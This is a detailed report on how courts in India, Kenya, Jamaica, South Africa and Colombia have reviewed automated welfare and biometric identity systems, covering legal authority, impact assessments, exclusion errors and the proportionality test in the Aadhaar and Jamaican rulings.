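# What courts in developing democracies demand of automated state decision systems

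## The systems, the courts and the force of their rulings

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person, such as whether a household may collect subsidised grain. Over about the past fifteen years, governments in India, Kenya, South Africa, Jamaica and Colombia have built or planned such systems, mostly to run welfare and identity schemes. People rejected by these systems, and organisations acting for them, have gone to court.

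Governments everywhere give much the same reasons for automating decisions. *Digital Welfare State and Fundamental Rights* (Formici, 2022) traces the trend to the austerity that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when ministries wanted to cut fraud and waste and hoped automation would also make decisions more impartial. Most of the software simply applies fixed rules, looks people up in existing records or compares fingerprints. None of the rulings described here concerns AI agents (software built on an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps with little human direction), so applying them to agents means arguing by analogy.

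### Fingerprints, databases and flags

A biometric identity system records a person's physical features and later checks them to confirm who the person is, a step called authentication. India's Aadhaar, which began enrolling people in 2010, stores fingerprints, iris scans, a photograph and basic personal details under a single number. Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, draws on about a decade of fieldwork in rural India to describe how authentication works at a ration shop. A 2013 law entitles roughly three quarters of the rural population and half of the urban population to cheap grain from these shops. Each month the shopkeeper connects a small machine to the internet, types in the household's ration card number and selects the family member who will authenticate. That person puts a finger on the scanner, and if the print matches the Aadhaar record, the machine releases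 the grain. After three failures the shopkeeper can send a one-time code to the mobile number on the person's Aadhaar record, but a household that can't authenticate either way gets no grain.

The state decides whether a household is poor enough to qualify when it issues the ration card, and this procedure does not test that again. A genuine cardholder who is rejected at the scanner is therefore someone the state has already accepted. This can happen because the network is down, farm work has worn the person's fingertips smooth, or the family changed its phone number and never updated the record. Many farming families in Rajasthan send a child to the shop because children's prints scan better, and the child misses school. The system logs these visits as successes. Mudliar obtained the state's authentication data and found that children from households below the poverty line were over-represented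 in it.

A database check compares a person's details with other records, such as tax or bank data, to decide whether they qualify. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government created in May 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, relies on several of these checks. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people receive the grant, worth R370 a month. Judge Leonard Twala described the process in the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Adults apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency, which pays the country's grants, compares each application with the records of the home affairs department, the tax authority, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also checks with the banks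 how much money reached the applicant's account that month. The income limit is R624.

People entitled to payment can be excluded before any check begins because they lack a smartphone or the skill to use one. The records may also be out of date. The organisations that sued cited a 2021 university study in which the unemployment data were one to two years old, so many people could have since lost the job that the database still shows. Bank records show the amount of a payment but not its purpose, so a one-off gift from a relative can be mistaken for income. Both sides in the case accepted that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants went unpaid each month.

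A wrong entry can also cause harm well beyond the office that made it. In Kenya, officials had registered tens of thousands of Kenyan Somali citizens as refugees. As a result, these citizens could not open a bank account, get a driving licence or claim government benefits (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

The remaining kind of software flags cases as doubtful before anyone has decided them, but does not refuse anyone directly. In the Indian state of West Bengal, election officials used software to flag voters whose entries looked inconsistent, for instance because a parent's name did not match an older roll. Formici describes a Dutch welfare system called SyRI, which pooled data from many government agencies, ran them through a risk model whose indicators stayed secret, and generated reports on people who might be committing fraud, whom officials could then investigate.

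The wrongful refusal comes after the flag, when an official may treat it as a finding or stop the benefit until the person clears their name. The person may not know there is anything to clear. Mudliar found that Indian databases often differ on the spelling of a name, a parent's name or a date of birth because of small data-entry errors. That research concerned welfare, not voting, but a program that searches for mismatches will presumably flag these errors along with fraud.

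### Two kinds of mistake

An exclusion error is refusing or cutting off a person who is legally entitled, and an inclusion error is accepting a person who is not. With given data, an agency can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. For example, a lower income limit on bank deposits catches more people with undeclared earnings, but also more people who received a small loan from a relative. Better data can reduce both errors, which is why so much of the litigation is about data quality.

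Governments tend to base their arguments on inclusion errors, or payments to people who do not qualify. South Africa's National Treasury told the court that a grant on this scale needs strong safeguards against fraud, waste and payments to people outside the intended group, and defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available. The argument has force because money paid to the wrong person cannot go to someone who qualifies. But exclusion errors are harder to detect. An auditor can find a wrong payment in the accounts, while a wrongful refusal looks the same there as a correct one, and people who never managed to apply do not appear at all.

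The South African figures show how large that last group can be. The applicants in the case told the court that the government estimated 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes under the limit. In March 2023 about 14 million people applied and the agency approved 8.3 million, so at least 10 million people under the limit went without the grant. At most 5.7 million of them had applied and been refused, which leaves more than 4 million who did not apply that month. The estimate considers only age and income, so some of those people may have been ineligible for other reasons. A study that looked only at refused applications would miss the people who did not apply.

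### Why judges can intervene

All five countries have written constitutions with a bill of rights that judges can enforce against the government. The right that challengers rely on depends on the system. In the disputes over biometric identity in India, Jamaica and Kenya, they argued mainly from privacy, because the state was collecting fingerprints and other personal data from whole populations. Kenya also has a 2019 data protection statute, which gave later challengers a more concrete basis for their claims than a constitutional principle.

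South Africa's constitution goes further and includes social rights. Section 27 gives everyone the right of access to sufficient food and social security, and obliges the state to widen that access over time within its available resources. A person can therefore argue that a badly designed application form violates the constitution, which would be hard to argue where welfare is purely a matter of policy. Winchester (2025), in *Where social and economic justice meet*, reads the grant judgment as an endorsement of this rights-based view of poverty. The reading is sympathetic, and Winchester once held a fellowship at the legal institute that represented the applicants.

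Rules on fair administrative action matter at least as much, though they attract less attention. They require officials to stay within their legal powers, act rationally, and give people a fair hearing, with notice of the case against them and a real chance to answer it. A court applying these rules can strike down a procedure without judging whether the policy behind it is wise. The judge in Twala relied on this distinction, holding that the grant had lost value unlawfully but declining to set a new amount, because budgets are for the executive to decide. The judge instead ordered the government to produce a plan.

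None of this would help much if every claimant had to sue alone. A person refused R370 cannot sensibly hire a lawyer to recover it, and someone who could not work the online form is unlikely to manage a court filing. The constitutions of India, Kenya and South Africa, in their text or as judges have read it, let organisations sue in the public interest. The South African applicants were the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities. They sued for themselves and for the public. A Nubian community group and the Kenya Human Rights Commission were among the petitioners in Kenya's first big identity case. Colombia instead made individual claims cheap. Anyone there can file a *tutela*, a fast action for the protection of fundamental rights, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026) puts the number that reach the Constitutional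 Court at more than 600,000 a year.

This report covers India, Kenya, Jamaica, South Africa and Colombia because in each a government introduced, or tried to introduce, a national digital system, often among people who depend on the state for food or cash, and a court with the power to stop the system gave reasons for its ruling. The courts also read one another's judgments. India, Kenya and Jamaica inherited English common law, South Africa did so in part, and the Kenyan judges who ruled on biometric identity in 2020 considered both the Indian and the Jamaican judgments. Colombia, a civil-law country, stands somewhat apart. Rich countries have had similar disputes, including the one over SyRI, but usually with better records and with claimants who are less likely to go hungry if a payment is missed.

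### What a ruling binds

A final judgment settles the dispute in the court that issues it. The parties must obey its orders, and lower courts in the same country generally have to follow the reasoning on which the result rests. The judgment may still be open to appeal, and a court's name doesn't reliably show its rank. India's Supreme Court is the country's highest court, but Jamaica's is a trial court below the Court of Appeal and, above that, the Privy Council in London. The High Courts of Kenya and South Africa also have two courts above them. Colombia's Constitutional Court is the highest court on constitutional questions, but its *tutela* rulings mainly bind the parties and influence other cases as precedent.

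An interim order is a temporary order that a court makes before deciding a case, usually to prevent harm that a later judgment could not repair. Kenyan courts have issued several. Mutung'u and Satar (2020) recount in *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* that opponents of the national identity database sued in January 2019, that interim orders in April let part of the project go ahead, and that judgment came only in January 2020. Enrolment had begun long before then.

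The dispute over Maisha Namba, the scheme that replaced it, shows how short-lived such an order can be. In July 2024 Justice Lawrence Mugambi paused the scheme while a petition by the rights group Haki na Sheria was pending. According to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*, he reasoned that if the scheme later proved unconstitutional, the damage would be hard to undo. He lifted the order eighteen days later. *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout* (Walter, 2024) reports one ground, that halting registration was immediately hurting very large numbers of people and so was not in the public interest. allAfrica reports another, that an earlier case had already settled whether the rollout could proceed. Neither order decided the petition. *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the rollout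 was still under way by July 2026.

What judges and parties say during a hearing has no legal force. On 25 August 2026 South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal in the grant case. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly shuts out people without phones or internet access and whether the government's kiosks were enough, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants' side called the system's error figures a "massive red flag". The court reserved judgment and had not ruled as of late November.

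The effect of a pending appeal on a ruling varies by country. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the orders under challenge. The High Court of South Africa (2025) gave the government leave to appeal on 18 March 2025, less than two months after Twala's judgment. The applicants had wanted the appeal confined to some of the orders, which would have left the others in effect. The court refused, reasoning that a partial appeal would delay the end of a case that affects almost thirty percent of the population. As a result, the January 2025 order to accept applications in person has not yet taken effect. Damons reports that the Treasury also insisted on holding back a permanent income support policy until the appeal court rules.

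In Kenya an appeal does not by itself suspend a judgment, so the losing side has to apply for a suspension. The government did so after the High Court quashed the rollout of its Huduma identity card in October 2021 for lack of an impact assessment, a written study of a system's risks made before launch (Kenya Law, 2021). Muthoni (2022), in *Kenya*, reports that three appeal judges refused because the government had applied too late and was already complying. The High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020) allowed the identity database to proceed on conditions. Muthoni (2020), in *Huduma Namba war lands in Appeals Court*, reports that the Nubian group, despite this partial win, appealed within weeks because it thought the design itself was flawed.

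The table gives the main rulings and where each stood in early December 2026.

| Country | Year | System | Outcome | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2018 | Aadhaar biometric identity | Supreme Court upheld its use for state benefits; struck down compulsory linking to bank accounts and phones | Final; ration shops still require authentication every month |
| Jamaica | 2019 | Compulsory national identification system | Supreme Court struck down the whole statute | Parliament passed a replacement law with voluntary enrolment in 2021 |
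| Kenya | 2020 | National identity database (Huduma Namba) | High Court allowed it on conditions | Nubian group appealed in February 2020; Maisha Namba has since replaced the scheme |
| Kenya | 2021 | Huduma identity card | High Court quashed the rollout for lack of an impact assessment | Court of Appeal refused to suspend the ruling in 2022; scheme since replaced |
| Kenya | 2024 | Maisha Namba digital identity | High Court paused the rollout by interim order | Order lifted after 18 days; 1.7 million cards by July 2026 |
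| Kenya | 2025 | Refugee records used to deny citizens documents | High Court at Garissa ruled for the citizens | Human Rights Watch was pressing for full compliance in February 2025 |
| South Africa | 2025 | Online application, database and bank checks for the distress grant | High Court declared several regulations invalid | Under appeal; judgment reserved since 25 August 2026 |
| Colombia | 2025 | Public health app | Constitutional Court held that refusing to disclose the source code violated the right to public information | Final |

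## Legal authority and impact assessment before launch

Judges who review an automated decision system usually start with its legal basis. Constitutions generally let the state limit privacy and similar rights for a public purpose, but only through law. If no law covers the collection of people's fingerprints, the challengers win, and the judges never have to weigh the system's benefits against its harms. Kenyan law also requires an impact assessment before launch. A court can fairly easily tell when the statute or the assessment is missing altogether. Cases are harder when a statute exists but leaves too much unspecified.

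### An identity scheme without a statute

The early precedent is the Philippine case *Ople v Torres* (1998). In December 1996 President Fidel Ramos issued an administrative order for a national computerised identification system. Each person would get a reference number, which government agencies would use with biometric technology to link their records. Senator Blas Ople sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the order.

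The government had argued that the order only told agencies how to coordinate their work, which a president may do without Congress. The court disagreed because a person without the number would struggle to deal with any agency, and a scheme with that effect on everyone needs a statute. It added that the order would have failed even if the president had the power to issue it, because it did not specify which physical characteristics agencies would record, who could see the data or what else it could be used for. The judges objected to letting officials decide so much about the system's purpose later, not to biometrics as such.

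Twenty years later, in 2018, Congress passed an identity statute that provides for fingerprints, iris scans and a facial image. The ruling forced legislators to vote on the scheme and write down its limits, though it did not keep biometrics out of Philippine identity cards permanently. India, by contrast, ran Aadhaar for years before Parliament passed the 2016 act, which the Supreme Court largely upheld.

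### Kenya's 2018 amendments

Kenya's government could cite a statute, so the High Court case *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020) was about how much such a statute must contain.

Kenya's Parliament used an omnibus act, which changes several unrelated laws at once, to create a national population register. The register would combine other agencies' records on every citizen and registered foreigner and give each person a number, the Huduma Namba. The amendments, which took effect in January 2019, defined biometric data to include fingerprints, iris patterns, earlobe shape, voice and DNA, and provided for collecting GPS coordinates. The government then ordered a thirty-day mass registration.

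The petitioners first challenged how Parliament had passed the amendments, and lost. The judges found that the public had enough time to comment between April and June 2018, that an omnibus bill was acceptable if people could take part, and that the Senate, which deals with county matters, had no role in a national register. But another bench of the same court later nullified the whole omnibus act for bypassing the Senate, and the government appealed.

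The petitioners won on DNA and GPS data. The court held that each needs its own specific legal authority, because DNA reveals information about a person's relatives as well as the person, and GPS coordinates can be used to track someone. The amendments named both kinds of data but did not set out the safeguards, the collection procedure or the extent to which privacy would be limited. The government had said that it would not collect either, but the petitioners answered that the law did not prevent it from doing so. The court voided the two provisions.

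The order calls the collection "intrusive and unnecessary" but declares it unconstitutional only to the extent that no specific legislation authorises it. A later parliament could presumably try to authorise the collection with a detailed law, but it would then have to explain why a court should no longer consider the data unnecessary.

The judges upheld the collection of the other biometric data, accepting that fingerprints and similar data were necessary for identifying people and that the scheme's benefits were in the public interest. But they found gaps in the rules governing the data. Parliament had passed the Data Protection Act only after the hearing ended, and much of it could not yet operate because there was no Data Commissioner, no register of the bodies handling data, and no regulations on sharing data between departments. The Act did not define a child, though the register covered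 children. No regulations governed the operation and security of the register itself, and the government gave no good reason for their absence. The court allowed the project to proceed only on condition that comprehensive rules were in place first.

### Exclusion and discrimination

The petitioners did much worse on the question that mattered most to the Nubian community, which was who the scheme would shut out. One of their experts, Anand Venkatanarayanan, explained why software that prevents double registration will turn some genuine people away. It compares a new fingerprint with those on file and flags a duplicate when enough points match. Age, sweat and manual work change a print, so no two scans of one finger match perfectly, and someone has to choose how many points must match. If that number is very high, a person whose prints have aged can register twice, but if it is low, the software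 wrongly matches some newcomers to people already enrolled and refuses them.

The judges accepted that people with poor fingerprints or no identity papers might be left out, and said regulations must provide for enrolling them. They did not think this risk made the scheme unconstitutional.

The Kenyan judges rejected the discrimination claim entirely. Nubians had complained that registration officers could demand extra proof of nationality from people in marginalised areas, which made it hard for many Nubians to get an identity card. The new register asked for existing documents at enrolment, and the government planned to tie services to the new number. The court held that the amendments treated everyone alike, that any fault lay in the older registration law, and that the evidence did not show a violation. The judges reached this conclusion even though they cited a 2011 decision in which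 an African Union committee on children's rights found that Kenya had violated Nubian children's right to a nationality.

This reasoning is weak where one system depends on another. A person who can't get the first document can't get the second, so a neutral enrolment rule extends the earlier discrimination to every service that requires the second. In the court's defence, the petitioners were largely predicting harm. The government did not announce the new card until November 2020, so the petitioners could hardly have shown that anyone had lost a service because they didn't have one.

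A direct challenge to the registration practice was more successful. JURIST's *Kenya high court affirms citizenship rights of Somali Kenyan nationals* reports that the High Court at Garissa held it unconstitutional to refuse identity documents to ethnic Somali citizens. The court gave the government 60 days to remove citizens wrongly listed in the refugee databases. The case concerned people officials had already refused, and similar challenges should probably start from such refusals too.

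### Data collected before the law existed

On 18 November 2020 Kenya's interior minister announced the rollout of the Huduma card. The Katiba Institute, which litigates to enforce the constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai went to court because no one had carried out an impact assessment. The Data Protection Act requires one, but the government had collected the data in early 2019, before the Act came into force that November. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court had to decide whether the requirement applied to data collected before the Act.

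Courts normally assume that a statute doesn't apply to the past unless Parliament made this plain or the words make sense no other way, because it is unfair to impose new duties on what people have already done. Ngaah held that the duty here was not new, since the 2010 constitution already protected personal information and the Act only gave effect to that right. Fairness also favoured applying the Act to the past, because the people with established rights to lose were the citizens whose fingerprints the state held. The state had put "the cart before the horse", in Ngaah's phrase, by collecting the data before passing the law, so it had to accept being judged by that law once it passed. The 2020 judgment had also already held that the Act covered the register's data, and that finding bound the government.

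The judge could have reached the same result on a narrower ground, without applying the Act to the past. The minister announced the cards a year after the Act took effect, and issuing cards means processing data again, so the judge could have required an assessment of that step. Under the broader reasoning, an agency that holds an old database cannot argue that data gathered before 2019 is exempt. But this is the reasoning of a single High Court judge, and a later court could prefer the narrower ground.

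Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's first Data Commissioner, had sided with the government, arguing that the Act did not apply to the earlier data. She also argued that the applicants should have used the Act's complaints procedure before suing. Ngaah replied that Kassait could not both rely on the Act and deny that it applied. But the procedural objection succeeded against Ghai, who as an individual should have complained to the Commissioner first or asked the court for an exemption. The Katiba Institute had no personal data in the register, so it could not use the complaints procedure and could go straight to court. An organisation in Kenya may therefore reach a judge sooner than the people whose data is at stake.

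Ngaah quashed the rollout decision and ordered the government to carry out the assessment before processing the data and issuing cards.

### What the assessment must contain

The duty comes from section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which applies when an organisation's use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Regulations made in 2021 give examples, including biometric data, automated decisions on access to services and the linking of separate datasets. Those examples would cover nearly all the systems described in this report. The assessment must include:

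- a systematic description of what the organisation plans to do with the data, and for what purposes;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the safeguards and security measures that will deal with those risks and show compliance with the Act.

The organisation must finish the assessment before it begins processing data, which includes collecting it. If the assessment shows a high risk, the organisation must consult the Data Commissioner and submit its report sixty days before processing starts. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders may never learn what the Commissioner approved.

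These judgments also have not settled how good an assessment must be, because in both Ngaah and the 2025 ruling described below, no assessment existed. The best available guide is the list of gaps that the 2020 judges identified. It suggests that an assessment of an identity system should explain how people without papers or with worn fingerprints will enrol, how the system protects children's data, who may share records with whom, and how the database is secured. An assessment that ignored these points would be easy to challenge.

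The Act exempts data processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest, which may be a loophole. *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please* (Agathis, 2026) cites a law clinic's view that identity documents fall under this exemption and so have less protection than other data. That view seems too pessimistic about section 31, because Ngaah applied that section to a national identity card.

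The review also depends on a young office. Kassait took office in the month the Huduma card launched, well over a year after the mass registration. allAfrica reports that Kassait, who was leaving in November 2026 after six years, recalled institutions replying "Who are you?" when the office began writing to them.

### The orders on Maisha Namba

In 2023 the government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, which consists of a lifelong personal number, a chip card, a digital identity and a population register. The Katiba Institute sued again. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Rollout of New Digital IDs* reports the institute's complaint that the state had violated section 31 a second time and was building on data illegally collected for Huduma Namba.

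In December 2023 Justice John Chigiti let the case go ahead and halted the rollout in the meantime. He found only that the institute had "an arguable case", the usual standard for letting a claim proceed. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* wrongly presents this as a ruling that the assessment was missing.

The halt kept thousands of Kenyans from getting ID cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog*, which reports about 10,000 applications a day. By the time Chigiti lifted the order in February 2024, the backlog had reached 600,000 applications, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. The Standard's *High Court lifts order stopping Maisha Namba rollout* explains that he had learned of a similar case in another division of the High Court and sent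 the institute's complaint there. He did not rule that the government was right about the assessment.

In a similar case, on a petition that Haki na Sheria filed on 20 December 2023, Justice Mugambi paused the Maisha Namba rollout for eighteen days in July and August 2024. The group had asked for the pause after the government announced a mass biometric enrolment campaign. *High Court slams brakes on Maisha Namba rollout* (Muthoni, 2024) quotes the order, which covered all four parts of the scheme.

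One of Mugambi's grounds for lifting it is hard to follow. He treated the Katiba Institute's earlier case as "determined on merits", in the words allAfrica quotes, but according to the February reports, Chigiti transferred that case without deciding it. If those reports are right, each judge left the question to the other, and neither tested whether the government's assessment was adequate. Agathis notes that the government did at least affirm that it had carried out an assessment and that the Data Commissioner had approved it.

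Mugambi went on to hear the constitutional claims, although Agathis reads the August ruling as in effect dismissing them. Namati's *Kenyan Citizens Who Struggle to Obtain IDs Still Blocked from Enrolling* describes the hearing, which began on 31 March 2025. Two experts testified for the petitioners, whom Namati supports. Laura Bingham, an international lawyer, said the scheme assumes that everyone can prove they are Kenyan. Tom Fisher of the campaign group Privacy International warned of data breaches, noting that a person can change a password but not a fingerprint. The petitioners asked the court to order the government to conduct, publish and act on an impact assessment.

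The case still appears to be undecided in early December 2026, three years after the petition. Meanwhile, the government has kept building the system. Macdonald (2026), in *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*, reports a plan to bring electronic birth notification to hospitals in the public health insurance scheme by December and link each birth to a Maisha number. Every newborn added this way makes it harder for a judge to order the government to start again.

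### Facial recognition at the state broadcaster

The assessment duty extends beyond national schemes. In 2025 the state-owned Kenya Broadcasting Corporation told its staff to record their attendance by facial recognition. The journalists' union objected in July and asked for a meeting. In September management announced that the system was ready and required staff to use it from the middle of that month. The union protested again and then sued.

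In *Kenya Union of Journalists v Kenya Broadcasting Corporation*, decided on 25 November 2025, the High Court of Kenya ruled against the broadcaster on every point. Justice Roselyne Aburili held that section 31 requires an assessment when new technology is used with sensitive data, and that the broadcaster had not carried one out. It had also ignored the staff's objections and failed to obtain their consent. The broadcaster breached the constitutional duty of public participation by refusing to consult, and breached the staff's right to information and the duty of transparency by withholding details of the system and its supplier. Aburili quashed the rollout and ordered the broadcaster to destroy the data already collected and swear within 30 days that no outsiders still held copies. The Data Commissioner was to supervise the deletion with union representatives present.

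This remedy goes further than the one Ngaah ordered in 2021, which let the government keep the data and do the assessment late. An agency that expects to lose its data has much less reason to collect it first and study the risks afterwards. But the broadcaster's lawyer conceded on the morning of the judgment and agreed to whatever orders the court thought fit, so no one argued the other side. A government defending a national scheme would contest several of these points, especially consent, since the Data Protection Act also allows processing without consent when it is necessary for a legal duty or public task. The ruling is therefore strong evidence of how seriously the court takes a missing assessment, but weaker evidence on the other points.

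### Whether the requirement changes the system

A government can respond to these rulings by passing the missing statute or writing the missing assessment, so the rulings may delay a system by a year or two without changing it much. Huduma Namba and Maisha Namba allow a rough test of this, because Maisha Namba followed two court defeats over Huduma Namba.

| Feature | Huduma Namba | Maisha Namba |
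|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Mass registration in 2019 | At birth, at 18 or on replacing a card; mass campaign announced in July 2024 |
| Database | One new master register | Master register alongside separate agency systems |
| DNA and GPS data | Allowed by statute until the court voided it in 2020 | No valid legal basis since that ruling |
| Impact assessment | None before the card launch | Done and approved, according to the government |
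| Papers needed to join | Existing identity documents | Existing identity documents |

Enrolment did change. Olage (2024), in *High Court Suspends Maisha Namba Rollout Amid Privacy Concerns*, describes three enrolment routes, all used when a person would be dealing with the registry anyway. Agathis adds that Maisha Namba is optional and does not store biometrics in its database, and concludes that the litigation prevented a more intrusive scheme. The first two claims need caution because they follow the government's own account, and at the 2025 hearing the petitioners' experts described a mandatory rollout and a central biometric database. The DNA ruling is also weak evidence that the courts changed practice, because the government had already said it would not collect DNA.

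The sceptics have a good case on exclusion. Biometric Update's *Kenya’s Huduma Namba digital ID scheme could exclude millions of citizens* reported in January 2021 that the Nubian Rights Forum expected the scheme to exclude up to five million people and accused the state of ignoring the 2020 judgment on this point. Four years later, experts opposing Maisha Namba also put the number of Kenyans without identification at about five million. Both figures are rough and come from challengers, but they show no reduction in the group after a new scheme and an assessment. Access to the data has hardly narrowed either, if the petitioners are right that more than 450 bodies would be able to use the database, as reported in Biometric Update's *Wide access to Kenya’s digital ID database too risky*.

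The largest step against exclusion was political. In February 2025 a decree, which no court had ordered, abolished the extra vetting that many Muslim and border communities had faced when they applied for a card. Namati's *One Year After Vetting Decree, Millions Of Kenyans Still Denied Citizenship* (2026) credits more than a decade of grassroots campaigning and finds that applications are faster a year on, though serious problems remain. The court cases may also have helped by keeping the subject in the news.

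IDEMIA, the French company that supplied Kenya's biometric kits, also faced a claim in Paris under a law that requires large companies to plan for human rights risks abroad. The claim ended in a mediated settlement. Agathis compares the company's plans from before and after the case. The 2021 plan placed invasion of privacy and discrimination in the lowest of four risk categories. The 2024 plan lets a data protection officer recommend abandoning a project, and advises that no one should be refused registration solely because software has detected a duplicate. The 2024 plan is closer to a useful impact assessment than anything the Kenyan government has published, but it is only advice and came years after Kenya bought the equipment.

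The requirement seems to change how a government collects data and what it must write down, but to do little for people whom older rules already shut out. It would probably do more if the old system kept running while a court examined the new one. During both Maisha Namba halts, people could not get any card, and in August 2024 that harm was one of Mugambi's reasons for letting the rollout resume. If an agency kept issuing the old card until the Commissioner had reviewed the assessment, applicants would not face a backlog when a court stepped in, and the agency would lose its best argument for lifting the order.

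## The proportionality test for compulsory biometric identity

A scheme can have a proper statute and a finished impact assessment and still limit people's rights too much. Judges use the proportionality test to decide whether the state has a good enough reason for limiting a right and has limited it no more than it needs to.

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court applied the proportionality test to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and let the government require it for welfare. Jamaica's Supreme Court applied the same test in April 2019 and, after studying the Indian judgment closely, struck down a compulsory national biometric scheme.

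### The four steps

The best-known version of the test comes from a Canadian drugs case, *R v Oakes* (1986). A statute presumed that anyone caught with certain drugs intended to sell them, unless the accused proved otherwise. Canada's Supreme Court held that the statute violated the presumption of innocence and then asked whether the government could justify it anyway. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes adopted the Canadian approach in the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), and set it out as four conditions:

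1. Purpose: the law pursues an aim important enough to justify overriding a right.
2. Connection: the measure can actually help to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: the measure limits the right as little as possible.
4. Balance: the benefit is greater than the harm to the right.

A law that fails any part of the proportionality test is unconstitutional. Oakes won because the law in his case failed the rational connection requirement. Fighting drug trafficking was a serious aim, but possessing a small amount of a drug does not show that someone plans to sell it.

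Judges disagree most about necessity. The Indian majority asked whether a less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. This test helps governments, because almost any less restrictive check will catch slightly less fraud. Sykes wanted the least harmful way of meeting the objective. The Canadian judge Beverley McLachlin had warned courts against striking down a law merely because they could imagine a milder one, but Sykes thought this too lenient. He reasoned that if the claimant can show a milder way that still meets the objective, the court has strong grounds to find a violation.

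The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Canadian approach, the claimant only has to show that the law limits a right, and the government must then justify the limit with convincing evidence. Sykes adopted the reasoning of Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, that the state wrote the law and should already have the facts that justify it, while a citizen usually has no means of gathering them. If the evidence on justification is evenly balanced, the claimant wins.

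### How the Indian majority applied the test

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged India's Aadhaar identity scheme in 2012, when no statute governed it. The Supreme Court of India first had to settle whether the constitution protects privacy, and in 2017 nine judges unanimously held that it does. Five judges then reviewed the scheme and its 2016 statute in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v Union of India*, decided on 26 September 2018. Almost 1.1 billion people had enrolled by then. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three judges, Justice Ashok Bhushan largely agreed in a separate opinion, and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented.

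The government easily established its purpose, which was to get subsidies to the people entitled to them, and it brought evidence that the money often did not arrive. According to the Jamaican judgment's summary, the Indian court heard that about half of the money spent on welfare and other programmes never reached the intended recipients. It also heard a much lower estimate, supported by a formal study, that only 15 of every 100 rupees got through.

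On connection, the majority accepted that Aadhaar would reduce the losses. Its check for duplicates makes it hard to enrol twice and collect two rations. The government relied on technical studies produced for the authority that runs Aadhaar. In a 2010 pilot with 40,000 people, for example, using irises and ten fingerprints together was more than ten times as accurate as using either alone.

The evidence here was weaker than the majority allowed. The studies examined whether the system could tell people apart, and the loss figures measured how much money went missing, but neither showed how much of that loss came from identity fraud. A fingerprint check can stop a shopkeeper from drawing grain in a dead customer's name, but not from giving a living customer four kilos and recording five.

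On necessity, Sikri concluded from the long history of fraud that no less intrusive measure would achieve the same result, and noted that the petitioners could not name one when the judges asked. The majority accepted in principle that the state bore the burden of proving proportionality, but the petitioners lost on necessity partly because they had not designed an alternative system, which is a lot to expect of people without access to the government's data.

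The majority looked closely at how much data the scheme collected. Besides biometrics, enrolment required only a name, date of birth, gender and address. The judges found that this was the minimum needed, that the scheme did not record the purpose of a transaction, that agencies' records stayed in separate databases, and that a body requesting an identity check could not keep the person's biometrics. The majority relied heavily on these findings in its balancing, because they supported its conclusion that the intrusion was minimal.

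Sikri treated balancing as a choice between a poor person's right to privacy and the same person's right to food and the other basics of a dignified life, which welfare exists to secure. The majority thought the intrusion was small and the benefit to hundreds of millions of people clearly greater, even though the biometric check would fail to recognise some genuine recipients.

The same reasoning did not save every use of Aadhaar.

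| Use | Majority's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits and subsidies paid from central funds | Upheld as compulsory | Stops losses at a small cost to privacy |
| Income tax | Upheld as compulsory | Helps to prevent people from holding several tax identities |
| Private companies | Struck down | A power to use Aadhaar "for any purpose" invited commercial exploitation of personal data |
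| Bank accounts | Struck down | The government did not show why it needed to link every account |
| Mobile phones | Struck down | A government circular imposed the requirement without a law behind it |
| School admission | Not allowed as a condition | Children aged 6 to 14 have a constitutional right to education |
| Authentication records | Six months at most, instead of five years | The government did not need to keep them longer |

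The ruling on banks shows that the majority could apply the test strictly. The government said linking would help fight money laundering, which is a serious aim. But banks already had other ways to identify customers, the rule treated every account holder as a suspect, and people who did not comply risked having their accounts blocked. The majority asked the government why milder measures would not be enough and got no adequate answer. It could have pressed the government harder on the same question when it considered welfare.

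The majority also confined officials' statutory power to demand Aadhaar for any "subsidy, benefit or service" paid for from central funds to welfare for disadvantaged groups. Officials cannot demand Aadhaar for a pension earned through work, for instance.

### Chandrachud's dissent

Chandrachud agreed that the state may target welfare and try to stop theft, but he warned in his dissent, which the court published separately as *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) v Union of India*, that "efficiencies can compromise dignity". He described how Aadhaar began as a voluntary identity card, became a requirement for subsidies and then spread to many other services, partly in breach of the court's own interim orders. He therefore objected that the statute was too broad. Words like "benefits" and "services" could cover almost any dealing between a citizen and the government, so the stated purpose set no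 real limit on the use of the Aadhaar number.

He was also less willing to assume that biometrics would work as promised. The state could not rely on accuracy figures alone when the people the system failed to recognise would lose food.

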